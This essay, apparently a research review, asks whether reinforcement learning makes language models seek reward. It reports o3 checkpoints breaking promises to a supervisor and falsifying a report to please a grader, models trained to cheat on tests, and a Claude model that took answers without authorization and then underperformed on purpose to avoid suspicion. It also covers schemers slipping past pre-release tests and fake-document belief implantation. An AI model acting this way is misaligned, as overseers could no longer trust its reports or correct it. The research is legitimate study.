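Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, had already trained networks like this. They used a model-free policy gradient method to train a small network with memory, which received its last action and last reward as inputs. In one experiment, they trained it on 20,000 pairs of arms, with 100 pulls per pair, then froze the weights and tested it on 300 new pairs. It did better than UCB and Thompson sampling, two standard bandit algorithms, but not as well as the optimal method. When they removed the reward input, it did no better than chance. These results average the best 5 of 100 training configurations, so they show what such training can produce, but not how often it does.

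Another of their experiments is close to Gwern's example. One arm gave a reward with probability $p$ and the other with probability $1-p$, and $p$ jumped during the episode, rarely in some episodes and often in others. The frozen network again beat the standard algorithms. It also seemed to adjust to new results faster when the jumps were frequent, although the pattern of rewards was its only information about which kind of episode it was in.

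In a third task there were eleven arms and five pulls. One arm gave a reward of 5, nine gave 1, and the last gave at most 1, but its exact reward revealed which arm gave 5. The trained network pulled the informative arm first, although the other arms gave more on average, and then pulled the arm that gave 5. The first pull may have been a habit, because the informative arm was always in the same position, but the later pulls could not have been, because they depended on what the first had just revealed.

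Neuroscientists have used the same idea to model animals. *Choice-selective sequences dominate in cortical relative to thalamic inputs to NAc* describes a network with frozen weights that learns when the better choice has reversed, suggesting one way a brain might do this without rapidly changing its synapses.

These experiments show that even a policy trained by a model-free policy gradient method can pursue rewards it observes. This refutes the broad reading of Turner's title, that such training never makes reward a target. It doesn't refute his prediction that agents won't value reward above everything else, because collecting the payoff is the task here, as it was with the levers. To test that prediction, researchers could show a robot "+1" on a screen whenever it puts trash in a can, and later give it a way to make the screen show "+1" without touching any trash.

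### From small networks to language models

In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) produced the same kind of learning in language models. They trained small Qwen 2.5 models on five-armed bandits with PPO, one of the two algorithms named in Turner's note. The prompt listed how often the model had pulled each arm and that arm's average reward. The trained models did about as well as UCB and Thompson sampling on new bandits, including in runs six times longer than those in training. But they were greedy and more likely than the untrained models to stop exploring too early and get stuck with a poor arm.

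In one version of the experiment, the training reward differed from the score in the prompt. The model received a training reward of 1 for choosing the arm that UCB would have chosen and 0 otherwise, while the prompt still listed the arms' payoffs. These models often collected higher payoffs than UCB did, by following a greedier variant of it. They may have learned to pursue the payoffs even when this lowered their training reward, but a model that had only learned to copy UCB, and made greedy mistakes, would produce the same result.

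Models without this training look less like Gwern's network. Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, tested DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5 on a bandit with one arm that gave a reward 75% of the time and another that did so 25% of the time. With little randomness in their answers, the models chose the better arm at least 95% of the time and changed arms after only 1–10% of their losses. They nearly always began with the arm called X, which was the better one, so this result doesn't show that they had learned which arm was better. When both arms gave a reward 25% of the time, the models still mostly chose one arm in at least 90% of runs, whereas people split their choices about evenly.

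This counts against the idea that language models generally explore and learn from reward the way the 2016 networks did. But it is weak evidence about what they would do after a swap. The arms never swapped, so staying with the same arm after a loss was usually sensible, and when the arms were equal, it didn't lower the expected reward. The models also had to answer with a single token, roughly one short word, which left them no room to reason about their results.

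## Whether training makes models pursue the grader's approval

In the bandit experiments, collecting payoffs was the whole task. In most reinforcement learning on language models, a user's request defines the task, while a grader, the process that scores the model's outputs, supplies the reward. This training could teach a model to do what users want, or to work out what the grader will reward and do that instead.

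A model that pursues the grader's approval would usually act like one that pursues what the user wants. If a user asks for a function that sorts names, and the grader tests whether the names come out in order, both models write the same function. Their outputs differ only when the grader rewards something other than what the user wants.

The obvious experiment is to give a model a prompt in which the grader rewards something other than what the user wants. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the user asked for an odd number, but a stray block of metadata described a grader that rewarded even ones. The model, a version of OpenAI's o3 from late in its training, gave an even number. But capable models often recognize these prompts as tests. GPT-5.5 did so when the prompt described graders and users who preferred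 different coding styles, and it wrote the code that users preferred. Another model chose the users' side because it expected graders to reward that choice, so siding with the user can also be a way of pleasing the grader. Reading the models' written reasoning helps only partly, since a model can act on a belief about its grader without mentioning it.

### Implanting opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research, therefore changed what the model believed and left the conflict out of the prompt. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Earning high reward doesn't by itself count as reward-seeking, because a model can score well without any concept of reward. The definition covers graders in training and tests, and monitors in deployment.

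To implant a belief, they had an AI model write about 4,600 fake documents, including news articles, memos and style guides, and fine-tuned the model under study on them. Some described OpenAI's grader as favoring list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python code, over ordinary loops. None showed an AI acting on this preference, because the model might then have copied the behavior.

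Implanting one preference at a time didn't work. For example, one model had been trained to please OpenAI's leadership. After fine-tuning on documents in which European law required comprehensions, it reasoned that the leadership must support European law, and it wrote comprehensions. A model that serves users could likewise infer that users want whatever the grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues solved this by implanting two opposite preferences at once. One copy of the model learned that the grader wants comprehensions and the developer wants loops, and a second copy learned the reverse. Their measure compares the two copies:

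$$\text{gap} = \ln\frac{p_G}{1-p_G} - \ln\frac{p_D}{1-p_D}$$

Here $p_G$ is the rate at which the first copy uses comprehensions after learning that the grader wants them, and $p_D$ is the rate for the second copy, which learned that the developer wants them. A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preference over the developer's. Each term is the log-odds of a rate. Højmark and colleagues use log-odds because a rate near 0 or 100% has little room to move. The same formula works for other habits, and for other parties in place of the developer.

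They checked the method on three models that they had trained to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, it identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, it still worked for two of the models, but the one trained to please users appeared to lean slightly toward the grader. The original model already leaned that way, and the training to please users had been the least effective of the three.

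### What changed during o3's training

The main experiment used four checkpoints (saved versions of the model) from a reinforcement learning run that built o3's capabilities and included no safety training. Højmark and colleagues made 36 fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint, covering three coding habits and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European law. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap between the grader and the other parties grew in the grader's favor from the early checkpoints to the late ones. The gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little.

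Coding style is harmless, so they also tested honesty. The model needs a restricted tool to finish a programming assignment, but can get access only by promising a supervisor never to use it. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and a leadership that demands honesty, and the other set reversed the two. The late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. The early checkpoint broke its promise 40% and 24% of the time in the same two conditions, respectively.

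The gaps in log-odds, calculated from these percentages rather than taken from the paper, are:

$$\text{late: } \ln\frac{0.87}{0.13} - \ln\frac{0.09}{0.91} \approx 1.90 + 2.31 \approx 4.2$$

$$\text{early: } \ln\frac{0.40}{0.60} - \ln\frac{0.24}{0.76} \approx -0.41 + 1.15 \approx 0.75$$

The belief about the grader multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and by about 68 at the late one.

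The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before the fine-tuning as it did after training on documents that said the grader rewards finishing the task, so the results don't show that the documents taught it to lie. Its behavior changed much more when the documents said the grader rewards honesty. It became honest, even though the same documents described a leadership that wanted the task finished, apparently because it expected honesty to score well. A second test, in which the model can falsify a regulatory report, gave the same pattern.

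A late checkpoint might also just absorb the documents better, or reason for longer and so recall them more often. The flat gaps between the other parties don't fully rule this out. If a model had always favored graders and was indifferent between users and European law, better recall would widen only the grader's gap. Højmark and colleagues examined these explanations and found that none adequately accounted for the change.

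They also applied the method to two models that Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, had trained to cheat on programming tests. On comprehensions, the average gap in the grader's favor was 86 percentage points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the gaps were 15 and 2 points. The documents never mentioned the cheats that these models had learned, which suggests that the training had taught something broader than a few tricks. But *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, which describes training the same two base models to cheat, reports that they carried the habit into new settings only partially and sometimes missed obvious shortcuts. A model can also learn a narrow trick, such as skipping difficult tests, without representing a grader. The increase in in-context hacking that Chen and colleagues saw after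 reinforcement learning may have been a habit of this kind.

### How far the result reaches

Most of the tasks were short programming exercises, and the o3 evidence comes from a single training run. The method also depends on the model believing the fake documents. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their recipe many times before it worked reliably, and in some tasks the models seldom recalled what they had learned. If the method finds no gap in a new model, the model may not be seeking reward, or it may not have believed the documents.

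*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports the first attempt to replicate the o3 result. The experiment used Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and the effect did not appear. This was a course project on a different model, so it doesn't overturn the o3 result, but it is a reason not to assume that reinforcement learning always has this effect.

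The measure also can't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake (terminally) from one that wants approval as a means to something else (instrumentally), such as avoiding changes to its goals. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* rejects the common view that the late o3 model just wants reward in the current episode, and says instead that "we can't tell what it is". OpenAI researchers had a related problem by the end of the run, when the model's reasoning about oversight had become so elaborate that they sometimes couldn't tell whether it thought it was in training.

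### Turner's forecast

Turner predicted in 2025 that reinforcement learning would not spontaneously produce a reward optimizer. He agreed to count the prediction as false if a published result showed a trained system that meets three conditions:

- Given a clear choice, it takes more reward without completing the task over completing the task without more reward, more than 70% of the time and across diverse tasks.
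- It acquired this behavior through standard reinforcement learning, not from instructions to maximize reward or from demonstrations of doing so.
- It tries to influence the reward signal itself, for example by changing the reward function or deceiving the process that assigns the reward.

The o3 result comes closest to meeting Turner's conditions for how the behavior arose. The tendency grew during a real training run, and the fake documents neither told the model to maximize reward nor showed an AI doing so. Because the model lacked safety training, the result doesn't describe the finished o3, but Turner's conditions don't require a finished model.

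The 87% figure is above Turner's threshold, but it measures a different choice. A model that breaks its promise gives up honesty, but it gets the reward and completes the task. In the coding-style tests, every version of the code completes the task. The odd-number request is closer to what Turner had in mind, because the model gave up the task for the reward, but Højmark and colleagues chose that example by hand. Across their tests for reward-seeking, the two o3 checkpoints took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42% of cases.

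The promise test also doesn't show an attempt to influence the reward signal, since the model deceives a supervisor and leaves the grader alone. In some other tests, o3 checkpoints searched for the grader or read its code in up to a third of samples, but reading a grader doesn't change it. A closer case comes from Anthropic, which, according to Højmark and colleagues, has documented a Claude Mythos model that gained unauthorized access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The model was trying to deceive whoever does the scoring, but one incident can't establish a rate above 70%. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026), which Turner co-wrote, also cites 2026 work at Anthropic as evidence that models can learn to get around an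 AI judge "by agentic means". The o3 result alone therefore does not falsify Turner's forecast.

Turner's own evidence is an earlier Anthropic experiment in which researchers tried to lead Claude step by step to alter its reward function. Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. He takes this as a sign that such systems don't care to tamper with their reward, and it does suggest that the model had no strong wish to. But a model that wanted reward and rarely thought of editing the code would tamper about as rarely. The low rate also matters less if training continues, because a million attempts would include about 240 cases of tampering, and if tampering earned high reward, each weight update would make it more likely.

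Turner also forecast where reward optimization would come from if it appeared. To rule out the possibility that a model is only acting out the stereotype of the reward-chasing AI, he asks for evidence that the behavior appears in a model never trained on text about AI, that it persists after the stereotype is removed, or, through a credible analysis, that reinforcement learning alone produced it. The o3 study doesn't address this possibility, so training may have strengthened an idea the model had already learned from text about AI.

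### Whether the strict sense matters

The late o3 checkpoint falls somewhere between Turner's categories of reward optimization and specification gaming. It changes its behavior to suit whatever it thinks the grader wants, which is more general than exploiting one badly written test, but the honesty experiments don't show it pursuing the reward signal itself. One LessWrong commenter had similarly thought that o3 wanted to "solve the task", with the task understood as something closer to what earns reward than to what people intend, but that it probably wouldn't seize the reward signal if it could.

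Some commenters think nobody should expect models to optimize reward in the strict sense. One compared it to evolution, which favored genes that spread but didn't produce people who want to spend their days copying their DNA in test tubes. The same commenter thought that a model in a well-built training system would rarely stumble on a way to overwrite its reward, so training would have few chances to reinforce doing so. Another disagreed, arguing that many people would stimulate their own reward systems if they could do it reliably, as drug addiction suggests, and that many of those who avoid drugs do so because drugs are a poor way to get reward. The comparison with drugs makes strict reward optimization seem possible, but it is weaker evidence that such optimization is likely, because drugs are much easier to reach than a protected reward function.

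The practical difference depends partly on what happens after release. If training has stopped, there is no reward signal to take control of. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) argue that a reward-seeker would then probably act as if it might still be in training, which could look much like ordinary good behavior. Højmark and colleagues are more worried, because without a grader, nothing keeps such a model's behavior in line with what its developers intend. If the model keeps learning while in use, as some of Turner's readers expect of the first human-level AIs, the reward signal is still there, and a strict reward optimizer has a reason to take control of it and time to find a way.

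Whether a model seeks approval for its own sake or as a means to another goal may matter more than either definition. A model that pleases graders only to protect another goal has no reason to continue once the graders lose their power over it, and it might never tamper with its reward before then. Some remedies don't depend on knowing the motive. Hu, Ward and colleagues confine the weight updates from detected cheating to a separate set of parameters, which they delete after training. In small models, this also removed cheating that their monitors had missed.

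### Why training might favor reward-seeking

Mallen and Shlegeris treat training as selection among the computations inside a model that influence its actions. A computation gains influence to the extent that it causes behavior that training strengthens. Suppose a coding model earns reward for each test it passes, and one test in ten is wrong. A model that pursues only correct code passes nine in ten, while a model that pursues reward passes them all, so training favors the second model. Turner's argument about the red object excluded this situation by assuming that reward always matched the goal.

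Models other than reward-seekers can also pass all ten. A schemer, which pursues reward so that it can keep its influence and advance some long-term goal, would pass them. A collection of narrower motives that together earn full reward, which Mallen and Shlegeris call a kludge, could pass them too. It might combine one motive for writing correct code with another for satisfying wrong tests. Of the three, the kludge is closest to Turner's picture of an agent made of habits for particular situations. Reward alone doesn't favor any of the three, so the outcome also depends on which motives are simpler, faster to compute or already present in the pretrained model.

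The main argument against kludges is that they fail on unfamiliar tasks. A model with no habit suited to a new task can still do well by working out what the grader wants, and training then strengthens that approach. *Physics of RL*, a March 2026 post that studies the question with a mathematical toy model, proposes that more diverse training therefore makes reward-seeking more likely.

A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose that in each task, a skill specific to that task starts out 100 times as common as reward-seeking, both earn the same reward, and each round of training doubles whatever succeeded. After ten rounds on one task, both have doubled ten times, so the ratio is still 100 to 1. Now suppose the ten rounds cover ten different tasks. If reward-seeking's gains in one task carry over fully to the others, it doubles ten times while each specific skill doubles only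 once, and it ends up about five times as common as each specific skill. If only half the effect carries over, each round on another task multiplies reward-seeking by about 1.4, and it ends up less than a quarter as common as each specific skill.

The result therefore depends on how well reward-seeking transfers between tasks, as commenters on *Physics of RL* pointed out. One added that arithmetic probably transfers well too, so varied training should also strengthen ordinary general skills. This is a good reply to the claim that varied training favors only reward-seeking, but the pressure toward reward-seeking remains, because a model can be good at arithmetic and still consult its beliefs about the grader.

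More recent work tries to measure these pressures in real training. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues introduce Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical account of which training pressures make a trait more or less common. They want researchers to have a shared way to test arguments about how traits spread, which so far have been mostly qualitative, using its measurements. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers the training of a language model, found that a behavior's starting frequency combined with its advantage under the reward predicted its later growth better than starting frequency alone.

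Training can also make a trait more common without the trait itself increasing reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) presents a toy model in which reward depends only on the quality of an action. A trait that tends to accompany quality still becomes more common, provided some actions show it at the start. Reward-seeking in o3 may likewise have grown alongside some other skill that raised its scores, so its growth doesn't prove that reward-seeking raised them.

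Selection could also matter less than these models imply. Mallen and Shlegeris accept that early accidents may shape an AI permanently. If training penalizes clumsy cheating a few times, the AI may never try the subtler version that would have earned reward, and their approach would then predict little. This is close to Turner's point that real agents don't try everything. One of their readers objected that they leave out reflection, in which a capable AI examines and revises its own motives.

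Developers also select among models when they test them before release. Mallen and Shlegeris suggest credibly offering a model a high reward for doing something harmful. A pure reward-seeker should accept, even though it knows that developers will then try to train the tendency out. A schemer that wants to be released has a reason to refuse, so this test could remove reward-seekers and leave schemers.
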